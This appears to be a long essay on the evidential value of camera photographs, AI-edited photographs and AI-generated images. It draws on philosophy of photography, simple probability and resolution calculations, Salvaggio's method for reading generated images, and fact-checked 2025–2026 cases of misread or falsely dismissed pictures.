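People went on trusting photographs partly because of professional norms. Documentary photographers may crop a picture or slightly rebalance its colours, but they risk punishment for most other changes, and viewers know this. Hyska finds an extreme version of this view in the work of the philosopher Dominic Lopes. On that version, trust depends entirely on norms, and even stick figures could earn the same trust under the right rules. Rini gives technology a bigger role. For a long time video was much harder to fake than a still picture, so anyone who doctored a photograph of a public event had to worry that a video of it would turn up. Generators now make convincing video too, which weakens that check.

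### When convincing fakes become cheap

Rini is mainly concerned with how recordings support the rest of public life. She calls them an epistemic backstop because they let people check what others say and give speakers a reason to be careful. In 1974, President Nixon's denials about the Watergate cover-up collapsed when he had to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere in the investigation. Rini thinks such dramatic corrections matter less than the everyday effect of recordings, which is that people speak more carefully about public events when they know someone may have recorded those events.

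Rini wrote mostly about sound and video, but she based her argument on the philosophy of still photographs. In a Berlin museum, she saw a painting of a Sicilian temple that did not match her memory of the place. A photograph settled the matter. The painter had moved the temple to get a better composition. Someone who believes a painting relies on the painter's skill and honesty, just as a listener relies on a witness. A photograph normally gives the viewer something closer to seeing the temple itself. Rini fears that repeated disputes over fakes will reduce recordings to testimony, only as reliable as the people who present them.

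The philosopher Don Fallis predicted something similar in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019). He said that where fakes are cheap and easy to make, videos and photographs would be "no more probative, than a drawing". A calculation with invented figures shows how this could happen. Before any picture appears, a rumour that a flood has closed the shopping street has a 10% chance of being true. If there was a flood, there is an 80% chance that someone posts a convincing picture of it. The calculation also depends on the chance that a convincing picture appears when there was no flood.

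| Chance of a convincing picture without a flood | Chance that the rumour is true once a picture appears |
|---|---|
| 1% (faking takes skill) | about 90% |
| 40% (anyone can generate one) | about 18% |

In the first case, for example, the probability that a rumour is true and has a picture is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, and the probability that it is false and has a picture is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, so about 90% of rumours with a picture are true. Cameras work the same way in both cases, and a genuine photograph of the flood depends on the water just as much, but it persuades a sensible viewer far less in the second case.

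Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, thinks that Rini conflates these two things. A viewer may need to trust someone's word that a picture is an unedited photograph. But if it is one, the viewer doesn't need to trust anyone's word about what it shows, and can find things in it that the photographer overlooked. Official blueprints, by contrast, may be accurate enough to believe without question, but everything in them passed through the mind of the person who drew them.

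Magnus is right about this, and the point is useful because investigators then know to establish where the file came from and whether anyone altered it. It helps people scrolling through a feed less, because they can seldom find out either. Examining the picture more closely is not a dependable substitute. Rini quotes the image-forensics researcher Hany Farid, who warned in 2018 that the makers of fakes can use machine learning to modify them until they pass forensic tests.

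Honest people with genuine photographs also lose something, which Hyska explains by distinguishing telling from showing. When the woman tells her insurer that a van blocked her shop door, she asks the insurer to take her word for it, whereas a photograph is supposed to be evidence even if the insurer doesn't trust her. This works only if the insurer believes that she could not, or would not, have fabricated the picture. Once anyone can make such a picture in seconds, showing her photograph may count only as telling.

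### What a generated image depends on

A generated image can have some connection with real things. Magnus asked a version of the Stable Diffusion generator for Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat and got a recognisable Lincoln with something like a pom-pom on the back of his head. The face depended indirectly on Lincoln himself, rather than on what Magnus believed about him, because the training data included photographs of Lincoln. Magnus argues that if Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the nose in the generated picture would look different too.

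Magnus uses a neglected part of Walton's paper to explain why this still falls short of a photograph. Walton imagined a machine that takes in light and prints a written description of the scene. The printout doesn't depend on any artist's beliefs about the scene, yet nobody would say that someone reading it sees the scene. Walton explained the difference by the mistakes people make. A reader can confuse a house with a hearse because the words are similar, while someone looking at a photograph is more likely to confuse a house with a barn.

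An image generator turns text into a picture, so it is open to both kinds of mistake. When Magnus misspelled Abraham Lincoln's name in a prompt as "Ehbruham Lynkon", the man in the picture no longer looked much like Lincoln. A spelling mistake can't change how someone looks in a photograph. In current products, a language model may rewrite the prompt first and could well correct the misspelling, but the picture would still depend on how software interpreted the words.

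Lincoln's face in the first picture is based partly on photographs of him, but the pom-pom comes from the request for a funny hat. A viewer can't tell from the picture alone which part came from which source. Even the face draws on photographs from different years, so the picture doesn't show Lincoln at any actual moment in his life.

The same goes for the man's rainy street. If wet pavements did not reflect shop lights, the training photographs would have been different, and the generated pavement probably would be too. The picture therefore carries some information about wet streets in general, but its particulars come from the prompt, the starting noise and the product's settings. Abell describes a similar case in drawing, where an artist facing a mountain ignores it and uses a stock formula for mountains. The resulting drawing need not depend on that mountain.

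Generated images generally don't depend on a particular event, but some do. A near-copy of a training photograph keeps much of that photograph's connection to its scene, and a picture based on a news photograph that the product found online may keep some. In both cases, a viewer would need the source photograph to know which details to believe, so it would be simpler to use that photograph as evidence.

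Philosophers also disagree about whether a generated image is a picture of anything. *Deepfakes and depiction* (2023) argues that a deepfake, like a drawing, depicts its subject only if its maker intends it to. On this view, if the man posts his picture as a particular street in Leeds, he is making a claim about Leeds, which may be false. *Depiction and synthetic images* replies that generated images are strong counterexamples to the rule that a maker's intention fixes what a picture depicts. A tram that the man never asked for would be an awkward case for that rule, since nobody intended it. Neither view would make the picture evidence about Leeds.

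### What an edit leaves intact

Users need to judge each part of an edited photograph separately. Magnus considers a picture made by pasting a photograph of a hat onto a photograph of Lincoln. The combination is false, since Lincoln never wore that hat, but each part shows something that was once in front of a camera. The kerb that the software put in place of the woman's van does not.

If the software changed nothing else, the picture is still good evidence of which pedestrians were on the street. But an edit can change what the untouched parts seem to show. A woman who stepped off the pavement to get round the van now appears to wander into the road for no reason, even though the software didn't alter her.

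If a generator redrew a whole photograph of a street, the number and positions of the pedestrians probably still match the scene, but only pixels that the software did not regenerate are secure evidence. *Conceptual and Moral Ambiguities of Deepfakes* describes such pictures as not photographic, even though they alter recordings made with a lens.

So AI editing alone is no reason to reject a photograph. If the woman removed a van from the left edge, the picture may still show who stood on the right, provided the software didn't change that side.

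### Why enhancement cannot reveal a face

People easily misunderstand AI enhancement because the result looks like a better view of the same thing. A small calculation shows why this impression is wrong.

A security camera has recorded a face as a greyscale square of 20 by 20 pixels, and someone uses AI to enlarge it to 80 by 80. The original contains 400 brightness values, each between 0 (black) and 255 (white), and the enlargement needs 6,400. Each original pixel becomes a 4 by 4 block, so the software must produce sixteen values for each one the camera recorded.

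To agree with the recording, the sixteen new values should average out to the old one. If the old value is 100, these two blocks both fit:

- sixteen pixels of 100, which average 100;
- eight pixels of 50 and eight of 150, which average (8 × 50 + 8 × 150) / 16 = 100.

The even block might be smooth skin, and the mixed one the edge of an eyelid, a scar or a few strands of hair. Even with only two shades, eight dark and eight light pixels can form 12,870 different blocks with the same average. The face has 400 such blocks, so 400 known averages constrain 6,400 unknown pixel values, leaving 6,000 undetermined.

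When a model enlarges a low-resolution face, it fills in the missing details with what is typical, given the neighbouring pixels and the faces in its training data. If the person has a scar much narrower than one of the original pixels, the enlarged face will probably lack it, since most faces in the training data have no scar there. If two people's faces produced the same original pixel values, the same software with the same settings and starting noise would produce the same enlargement for both. An investigator therefore can't use the enlarged face to determine which of them the camera recorded, however sharp it looks.

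Shrinking the result back to 20 by 20 and comparing it with the recording can expose a bad enlargement. But a match doesn't confirm that the enlargement is accurate, because any face with the right averages would match.

The small picture might still rule out a suspect with a thick black beard, which would usually darken the lower rows. If there are more frames and the face shifts by a fraction of a pixel between them, each frame records slightly different averages, and software can combine them to recover real detail. With only one frame, an investigator would do better to shrink clear photographs of the suspects to 20 by 20 and compare them with the original recording, allowing for differences in light and angle. Several suspects may fit, an uncertainty that the enhanced face would not have shown.

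The same goes for the distant shop sign in the woman's street photograph. Only a closer photograph or a visit to the street can show what it says.

### Reading a generated image as evidence about its training data

A generated image may be no evidence of an event and still be evidence about the system that made it. Eryk Salvaggio, who writes the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, makes the strongest version of this claim. In Cybernetic Forests' *How to Read an AI Image*, he calls every AI-generated image "an infographic about the dataset". He means that the picture displays patterns in the training data, and with them the choices of the people who took, captioned and collected the pictures. His method has six steps:

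1. Generate images until one of them catches your eye.
2. Describe it literally, including the dull parts.
3. Generate more from the same prompt. Nine fit neatly in a grid, and he has sometimes made 90 to 120.
4. Note what the images share and render well, and what is missing or distorted.
5. Ask what the training data must contain, or lack, to explain this, and look at the data if possible.
6. Go back to the first image with the explanation in mind.

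Salvaggio prompted OpenAI's DALL·E 2 for studio photographs of humans kissing. All the couples were a man and a woman, only one was multiracial, and the lips never met convincingly. OpenAI had not published the model's training data, so he searched for "kissing" in LAION, the open collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Almost all the results showed women kissing women, so the lack of same-sex couples in DALL·E 2's images may not mean that its training data contained few of them.

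Salvaggio then looked at OpenAI's filters. The company had removed sexual content from its training data, and it reported that its first attempt at filtering had reduced the number of women in generated images. In 2023, a request for two men kissing produced a picture, while a request for two women kissing triggered a warning about explicit content. Salvaggio infers that the training filter may have removed pictures of women kissing too. This is plausible, but he could not check it, because LAION was another company's source of training data and nobody can tell from a blocked request which pictures the developer deleted before training.

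An older case supports his claim better. Salvaggio noticed that StyleGAN, a face generator, distorted the faces of Black women more than others. He guessed that its training data contained too few of them, and this time he could check. Black women appeared in less than 3% of the pictures and white women in nearly a quarter. StyleGAN made faces without a text prompt, and people didn't use it through a chat product, so the connection between data and output was easier to see.

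In current products, the proportions in generated pictures depend on much more than the training data. Guidance, the setting that makes a picture follow the prompt more closely, can exaggerate an imbalance in the data. Suppose 70% of the training pictures captioned "a judge" show men and 30% show women, while pictures of people in general are evenly split. In an idealised model, a guidance strength of w turns odds of 7 to 3 into odds of 7ʷ to 3ʷ. With w = 2 the odds are 49 to 9, so about 84% of the generated judges are men. With w = 5 it is nearly 99%. Real generators follow this formula only loosely, but it shows why the proportions in the output can't be taken as the proportions in the data.

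Tuning on human preferences can shift the result again, towards whatever the raters liked. Prompt rewriting can reverse the result. After OpenAI began adding words such as "gay", "Black" and "Asian" to prompts, the kissing couples in Salvaggio's images became diverse. A reader who treated the new pictures as an infographic about the training data would have drawn the wrong conclusion about that data.

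Chance matters too, especially with few pictures. If a product shows a woman in 30% of its pictures of judges, a single picture will show a man seven times out of ten, and a grid of nine will contain no women about 4% of the time. If the true share is 10%, a grid of nine will be all male about 39% of the time, so a user who sees one can't tell whether the product rarely shows women or never does. At the same 10% share, a set of 100 independent pictures would be all male about three times in 100,000.

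Salvaggio allows for some of this. He presents the method as a source of questions rather than statistical claims, and recommends testing an idea on pictures that the user did not pick for being interesting. This test is essential because someone who collects only striking pictures will find a striking pattern whether or not the generator usually produces it.

### From one picture to an audit

An audit of stereotypes generates many images from fixed prompts, instead of relying on a single picture, and counts what appears in them. According to Cybernetic Forests, the news site Rest of World applied Salvaggio's approach on a large scale in 2023, generating thousands of images to see how a model stereotyped different kinds of people. A sample that large almost eliminates the role of chance, but it does not separate the remaining causes. If a product rewrites prompts, the counts reflect that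 rewriting along with every other influence on the images.

Researchers can investigate why a model produces the images it does if the model is open. They can turn guidance down, switch off any prompt rewriting, compare the model before and after preference tuning, and count the relevant captions in the training data. With a closed product, they can establish what images users receive, which is often what matters to the public, but they can only guess why users receive them.

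Whether generated images are found to be distorted also depends on what they are compared with. If 90% of generated judges are men, the images misrepresent a country where 60% of judges are men, but they may accurately reflect a training collection where 90% of the pictured judges are men. Someone worried about stereotypes in schoolbooks will want the first comparison, while testing Salvaggio's claim about datasets requires the second.

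Results from 2022 and 2023 are now out of date. Salvaggio found that DALL·E 2's output could change from one day to the next, and OpenAI has replaced the model several times since. An audit result therefore needs a date, a product name and a version. A finding about DALL·E 2 can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT Images 2.5 shows women as judges. Salvaggio also notes that more varied output doesn't prove that the underlying model has changed. A product may add a few words to the prompt without changing the model's old associations, which can still influence other pictures.

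A generated image is at best a rough guide to what something usually looks like. It may show a common object such as a bicycle accurately, because the training data contained many bicycles from every angle. For a rare plant or a regional style of dress, the model may produce something more common instead, and the picture may look just as convincing. A few captioned photographs from a reliable source would be a better guide.

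### Three questions for three kinds of picture

| Question | Camera photograph | AI-edited photograph | AI-generated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this happen? | Good evidence of what was in front of the lens, but not of what lay outside the frame or whether someone staged it | Good evidence only in the parts that the software left alone, and a removal can change what those parts seem to show | No evidence, even if the event did happen |
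| Who is this? | Can support an identification if the face is clear enough | As good as the photograph if the face is untouched; if AI enhanced or redrew the face, go back to the original | No evidence that the person was there; a likeness may come from training photographs, a picture supplied as input or coincidence |
| What does such a thing usually look like? | One real example, which may be unusual | One real example, with plausible guesses in the altered parts | A rough guess, shaped by the training data, the prompt, chance and the product's settings |

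## Reported cases of images that were misread

News organisations and fact-checkers documented many misread pictures in 2025 and 2026. Some people took details generated by software as a record of events, while others rejected genuine photographs as fake. Examining the pictures more closely would seldom have helped either group.

### A damaged bridge in Lancaster

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District in north-west England. Nobody reported any damage, but a picture spread on social media that seemed to show the Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, partly collapsed. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains across the intact bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The closure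 delayed 32 passenger and freight services.

Accounts differ on how the picture was made. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) calls it an AI-edited photo. Lord Hendy, the rail minister, called it AI-generated in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). Two weeks after the earthquake, the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) noted that the picture's precise origin was still unverified.

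*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) cites the closure as an example of the disruption that one misclassified image can cause. But Network Rail did not have to believe the picture was real to stop the trains. Hendy said that it treated the picture like any unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public. Staff inspected the bridge while others checked driver reports, security cameras and structural sensors.

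Hendy was defending the railway's conduct, but the policy makes sense. Let p be the chance that the bridge is damaged, C the loss from closing the line, and L the loss from sending a train onto a broken bridge. Closing the line is better whenever p × L is greater than C. If L is 10,000 times C (an invented figure), closing is better whenever p is above 1 in 10,000, so a controller who puts the chance of damage at only 1% should still stop the trains.

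Knowing that anyone can make such a picture in seconds might have discouraged people from sharing it, but it would not have kept the line open. Examining the picture closely would not have kept the line open either, because even a visible error that exposed the picture as a fake would not have shown that the bridge had survived the earthquake.

### A face behind a mask

On 7 January 2026, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in bystanders' videos, but pictures of him without one circulated within hours. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), they appeared to come from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which users had asked to "unmask" him.

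The camera had recorded only the mask over part of the agent's face, so Grok generated plausible features for that part. Lead Stories (2026) found that nobody had recorded the agent without his mask before or after the shooting. Some people shared the resulting image to try to identify him, and one Facebook user asked anyone who recognised the man to call the Minneapolis police.

The name Steve Grove began to circulate with the pictures. Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, woke up to strangers attacking him on Facebook. He had never been to Minnesota, and he pointed out that he has 20 inches of hair. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that Meta removed his personal account and rejected his appeal. Another Steve Grove is the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, which said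 it believed it was facing a "coordinated online disinformation campaign". The Star Tribune, NPR and others identified the agent as a different man.

It is unclear how much of this harm the generated face caused. Tuquero notes that the gun shop owner resembles the man in the pictures, but NPR could not establish where the name came from. The publisher may have become a target only because of his name.

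Knowing how generators work would have been especially useful here. The people who asked Grok to remove the mask knew that AI had made the face, but those who treated it as an identification apparently didn't know that it was invented. Comparing versions would have given them a clue. The man was smiling in some and his hands had moved in others, so they could not all be accurate. Matching versions would have proved little, because one model can produce the same invented face twice. Someone who saw a single copy with no mention of Grok would have needed to find the video and see the mask to find out.

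### Sharpened pictures of real events

Later in January, federal immigration agents shot Alex Pretti, also in Minneapolis. A genuine video showed him falling to his knees with a phone in his hand. Someone used AI to sharpen a grainy frame from the video. Some people who saw the sharpened version thought he was holding a weapon, according to the AFP report *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

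The sharpened picture had other faults that were easier to see. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found in *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) that an agent's head and hands were missing and a leg had merged with a gun on the ground. A viewer who noticed the missing head had good reason to distrust the object in Pretti's hand as well, but would have needed the original footage to see what he had been holding.

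Enhancement can also change how large an event appears. After Iranian strikes on 1 March 2026, a picture of a huge fire near the airport in Erbil, Iraq, spread online. The Express Tribune reports that the original photograph showed the same scene with a much smaller fire, a smaller column of smoke and duller colours. People who saw only the altered picture were right that there had been a fire, but they could not judge its size.

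A picture from Kuwait could have led people to the opposite mistake. It showed an American pilot kneeling in front of a local man after parachuting from his jet. The pilot had four fingers on each hand, and the file contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output. Someone trained to look for such signs might have concluded that the scene never happened. AFP found a blurry earlier version that appeared to be genuine, along with a video of the same scene and satellite images that confirmed the location. The meeting seems to have been real, but the fine detail in the pilot's face was not in the blurry version. A sign of AI in a picture is a reason to look for an earlier copy, but it doesn't settle whether the event took place.

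### Tears added to an arrest photograph

On 22 January 2026, federal authorities announced the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that disrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. At 10:21 a.m. Eastern time, Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph of the arrest on X in which Levy Armstrong looked calm. At 10:54, the White House posted a version in which she was sobbing.

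The Associated Press compared the two images in a fact-check carried by The Journal's *FACT FOCUS* (2026). The badge of the person behind her and the lights shining through a curtain were in the same positions in both, which indicated that they were the same photograph rather than two taken moments apart. Her lawyer, who was at the arrest, said she had been composed throughout. She released her own video of the arrest the next day, according to Fortune (2026).

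The White House X account altered a photo of a protester to add tears and did not disclose the change. When people objected, the White House deputy communications director wrote that "the memes will continue". AFP treated this reply as an indirect acknowledgement of the alteration in *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

It is less certain that the White House used AI. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that a first check with Google's SynthID tool indicated that Google's AI had altered the picture, but a later check found it authentic. Google could not explain the discrepancy. The comparison with Noem's post is much better evidence because it proves that the picture was altered, whatever software the White House used.

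The defence lawyer Jeffrey Lichtman told The Intercept that the picture made Levy Armstrong look weak and scared, which some people might take as a sign of guilt, and that it could conceivably prejudice her case. Another lawyer, Ron Kuby, doubted that the picture would lead a judge to dismiss the charges or impose any meaningful penalty. Both were speculating about a case that had just begun.

NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* describes the altered picture as highly realistic, with no watermark or other sign of a change. Viewers who saw only that version could not have told from the picture that it had been altered. Knowing that an edit can change only the expression in a photograph helps viewers know what to doubt, but they would still have needed Noem's post or the video to learn how Levy Armstrong had looked.

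### Genuine photographs dismissed as AI

On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that later checks confirmed the photograph was authentic, but doesn't say what the checks involved. According to the paper, the victims had to prove that the deaths and their grief were real.

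A fake picture of the same burials, showing people leaning over body bags, was also circulating, and the British MP Zarah Sultana was among those who shared it. The account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact could find said it had posted the AI-generated picture "symbolically". Looking closely did help in this case, as Siwei Lyu, an expert in digital forensics, noticed that several shrouds bore identical portraits and that other portraits were only smears. But someone who learned that this picture was fake could easily have concluded that the burials or the photograph of the graves were fake too.

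Alimardani and Rigot describe how governments can benefit from such confusion. In April 2026 a commentator posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran, claiming it showed the killing of protesters in January. Fact-checkers exposed it. The killings were real, but Iran's government could now point to the discredited picture when it dismissed genuine evidence of them. The term "liar's dividend", from 2018, refers to the advantage liars gain when people know that convincing fakes exist.

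People also dismiss genuine photographs because they misapply what they know about artefacts. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being AI-generated. They cited the garbled English embroidered on his blanket. Misspelled text is a well-known fault of older image generators, but is also common on cheap textiles. He spent hours arguing that he was a real person.

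Technical language can make a mistaken claim of manipulation more persuasive. In March 2026 The New York Times published a photograph of a huge crowd in Tehran, and an X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute said it had found signs of manipulation, including a uniform noise texture and suspiciously regular flags. The newspaper replied that its photographer had taken the picture on 9 March and that the analysis relied on a re-posted copy, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*. Social networks often compress pictures again when users upload them, which discards fine variation between neighbouring pixels and can leave unnaturally smooth or repetitive textures. Anyone testing a picture for manipulation should therefore start with the earliest copy available.

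The New York Times had an obvious interest in defending its photograph, but it also named the photographer, the place and the date, which others could check. The accusers offered only their reading of the pixels. In June 2025, people with even less evidence accused California's governor, Gavin Newsom, of posting AI images of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor. Miller (2025), in *Fact Check*, found that their evidence consisted of unexplained red arrows pointing at unremarkable details. The San Francisco Chronicle had published the photographs the same day.

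Chatbots have given wrong answers about where images came from. *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025) reports that ChatGPT and Grok both wrongly placed the photographs in Afghanistan in 2021. Newer models make similar mistakes. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT neutrally worded questions about the claims it was checking. Some answers identified pictures from other places as being from Iran or Israel, or described AI-generated political banners as real.

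Looking closely at a photograph can't prove it is genuine. People accused one photographer of faking both his surf pictures and his flamingo pictures on the same day. He took a television reporter to where he had shot the surf, and the flamingos turned up too, according to PetaPixel's *Photographer Has Two Sets of Photos Falsely Accused of Being Fake* (2026). Few people could defend a photograph this way, especially one taken in a war.

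### A ruler in a medical journal

On 18 April 2026, the New England Journal of Medicine published a photograph of black casts taken from the airways of an 87-year-old man who had been exposed to a forest fire, with a tape measure at the top for scale. A commenter on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss scientific papers, noticed that the numbers on the tape started at 30 or 40 and were out of order. The authors admitted that they had used an AI tool to move the tape, and said they had not known the journal's rules on altering images. They retracted the report on 29 April, according to Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (2026).

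Xiangdong Mu, a co-author, told Retraction Watch that the scale on the tape was accurate and that only the numbers had been slightly disordered. This is hard to accept without seeing the original, because software that scrambled the numbers may have redrawn the marks too, and that would change the data. To use invented figures, suppose a cast is 500 pixels long and the real tape has 50 pixels to the centimetre, so the cast measures 10 cm. If the software redraws the tape with 55 pixels to the centimetre, a reader will measure 500 / 55, or about 9.1 cm, even though the cast has not changed.

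Readers disagreed about how serious the offence was. One commenter on Retraction Watch thought it looked like an honest mistake and wondered whether a correction with the unaltered photograph would have been enough. Another asked how anyone could trust the rest of the picture after the authors had altered the scale. That concern is reasonable because some AI editors regenerate the whole picture. Mu says that the edit left the clinical findings untouched and that the journal has the original images. Comparing them with the published version would show whether anything else changed.

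The authors would have avoided the mistake if they had known that an AI editor can redraw parts of an image they did not ask it to change. Readers caught it only because the tool edited the image badly. The PubPeer commenter's main clue was the incorrect numbers, which Mu remarked would have been easy to correct with AI.

Li (2026), in *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI, tricking even academic journals*, mentions this retraction alongside two from 2024 of papers with AI-generated figures of biologically impossible structures. An informed reader could spot those errors. Li, who studies science communication, is more worried about realistic pictures that change small details and get past reviewers. People judge a scientific picture partly by how technically sophisticated it looks, whether it comes from a trusted institution and whether it fits what they already believe. The picture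 of the casts looked technically sophisticated and came from a trusted institution.

Specialists also struggle to tell whether an image is fake. Elisabeth Bik, who works in image forensics, says she sees many papers with western blots (pictures of dark bands that indicate proteins in a sample) that do not look real. But she told Nature that there is "no smoking gun", and that looking odd is not enough evidence to write to an editor (quoted in The Week's *How AI-generated images are threatening science*). Most of the falsified images that people now identify were published years ago, which experts take as a sign that newer fakes are better rather than rarer. That may be right, though investigators also need time to find fakes of any quality. Software helps them, but it has difficulty keeping up with the scale and complexity of the problem, according to Times Higher Education's *New tools help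 detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026).

### What case reports cannot show

Journalists tend to cover a misread picture when it stops trains or involves a public figure. Their reports can't show how common such errors are, because nobody knows how many pictures people judged correctly or how many mistakes went unreported. Databases that draw on news coverage have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database lists only one report under its entry for the "unmasked" agent, although NPR, PolitiFact and Lead Stories all covered the pictures.

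Known cases also leave out the errors that are hardest to detect. The fact-checkers who examined the arrest photograph had the original to compare it with, and Network Rail could send someone to the bridge. A faked picture of an event that nobody else recorded may never be exposed. A genuine photograph may also stay discredited because its photographer is dead or afraid to come forward. Published cases probably make these errors look easier to correct than they are.

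Controlled tests can measure how often people misjudge the pictures in the test. Kamali and colleagues showed 32 US intelligence analysts a roughly even mix of real and AI-generated images. Before any training, the analysts judged 72% of the images correctly. But they knew that some of the images were AI-generated and had unlimited time to decide, so their 28% error rate can't be applied to people scrolling through the news.

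Case reports can't establish whether AI literacy would have changed the outcome. An X user who understood that Grok invents faces might have kept the picture private or been angry enough to post it anyway. Some of the people whose accounts dismissed the photograph of the graves in Minab may have cared more about the politics than about whether it was real. To find out whether an explanation improves people's judgement, researchers need to give it to a randomly chosen group and compare that group with people who did not receive it.

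## What people believe about how generated images are made

News reports can't show whether the people who asked Grok to unmask the agent in Minneapolis thought it was finding his face, working it out or making it up. Researchers have asked non-experts how they think image generators work, but mainly in small studies. The large surveys cover chatbots or AI in general. Three ideas about image generators recur in the answers: the system looks up existing pictures, it mixes them together, or it understands what it draws.

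### A Finnish survey from 2022

In 2022, visitors to a public science event at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland received flyers inviting them to fill in an online questionnaire at home. Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation*, asked them to explain in their own words how a system that turns text into images works. Thirty-five people answered:

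- 21 (60%) showed no strong understanding, and many of them wrote only that the system "generates" images from keywords.
- 13 described a search engine retrieving pictures.
- 11 described mixing or combining existing pictures.
- 8 had some understanding of the process, but only 4 people separated training from generation.

These groups overlap because one answer could contain several ideas. One visitor imagined "some kind of huge photo library" in which each picture is labeled with the word that describes it best. Another thought the software would take a photograph of a vase on a table and replace the vase with a photograph of a cat.

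The survey is weak evidence about the public because 24 of its 35 respondents were students, only 12 had ever tried a generator, and a single researcher sorted the answers. Even if the sample had been random, a result of 13 out of 35 would be compatible with anything from about 23% to 54% of the population. More recent interviews with eight artists and hobbyists, reported by Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, also point to gaps in understanding, since most of the participants wanted to know more about how these systems interpret prompts.

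Participants who misunderstood how images are generated did not always draw wrong conclusions about what pictures can prove. One Finnish participant thought the system fuses parts of existing images, but also wrote that "a photo isn't as reliable proof as it used to be". Another suggested using generators to reconstruct crime scenes. That might be harmless if the picture only illustrates a witness's account, but not if a jury takes it as showing what happened.

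### What larger surveys add

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults about chatbots and published the data. The blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses the data and reports what respondents thought a chatbot does when it answers a question.

| What the chatbot is doing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
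| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the correct answer and 44% choosing the database. Among all respondents, 39% knew that a chatbot learns to write by reading huge amounts of text, while a third thought that programmers had written rules for it.

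The 45% probably overstates how many people firmly believe in a database. The four shares add up to 100%, so people with no idea apparently had to pick an answer, and they may have picked the database because many familiar computer systems look things up. Many chatbots can also search the web before they answer, so a user may have watched one do this. In the Finnish survey, which offered no ready-made answers, most people showed no clear theory.

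Most people know that these systems make mistakes. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Only 51% of the Searchlight respondents picked the right meaning of an AI "hallucination", and 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. That question tests vocabulary as much as understanding, though. According to *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), which surveyed 960 people in the US, most people know about failures they can see in the output but often miss those that come from how developers collect and use data. So someone may know that a generator draws strange hands but not that it learned what a wedding looks like from the captions on its training images.

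The same three ideas appear in looser descriptions of AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected almost 12,000 metaphors for how AI works from US adults between May 2023 and August 2024. The metaphors included a library, a brain and a chef combining ingredients. The researchers told participants that accuracy didn't matter, so someone who wrote "brain" may not believe AI works like one.

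### If the system looks pictures up

Someone who believes that a generator retrieves pictures may assume that an original exists. They would then think that a generated picture of a collapsed bridge shows a bridge that really collapsed, even if the caption names the wrong one. They might also accept Grok's picture of the agent as a photograph of him that Grok had found online.

A reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture on the web, will usually find no earlier copy of a newly generated image. A viewer who believes that generators only retrieve existing pictures may therefore mistake an empty result for evidence that the picture is a new photograph.

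The "photo library" in which every picture carries a word is a fair description of the training data, which consists of huge collections of captioned pictures. The mistake is to think that the model searches this library when someone enters a prompt. But some products now search the web for pictures to use as extra input, and a model can reproduce a few of its training pictures almost exactly.

The blog post's author fears that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers will trust them too much, but doesn't test whether they do. Some interview evidence links people's ideas about a system to their trust in it. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people use two chatbots to book a hotel and draw where their personal data went. ChatGPT passed the request to another company's booking service, while Google's Gemini used Google's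 own. Participants had a simpler, more consistent idea of ChatGPT's arrangement and trusted it more. The study was about privacy, and interviews can't establish whether the simpler idea caused the greater trust.

### If it mixes existing pictures

People who believe that image generators mix existing pictures see a generated image as a collage of copied parts. They may reject the scene as a whole but still believe that each detail was once photographed. This would be reasonable if someone had pasted a photograph of a hat onto a photograph of Lincoln, but it would be wrong for a generated image of Lincoln in a pom-pom hat, because the pom-pom need not match any hat ever photographed.

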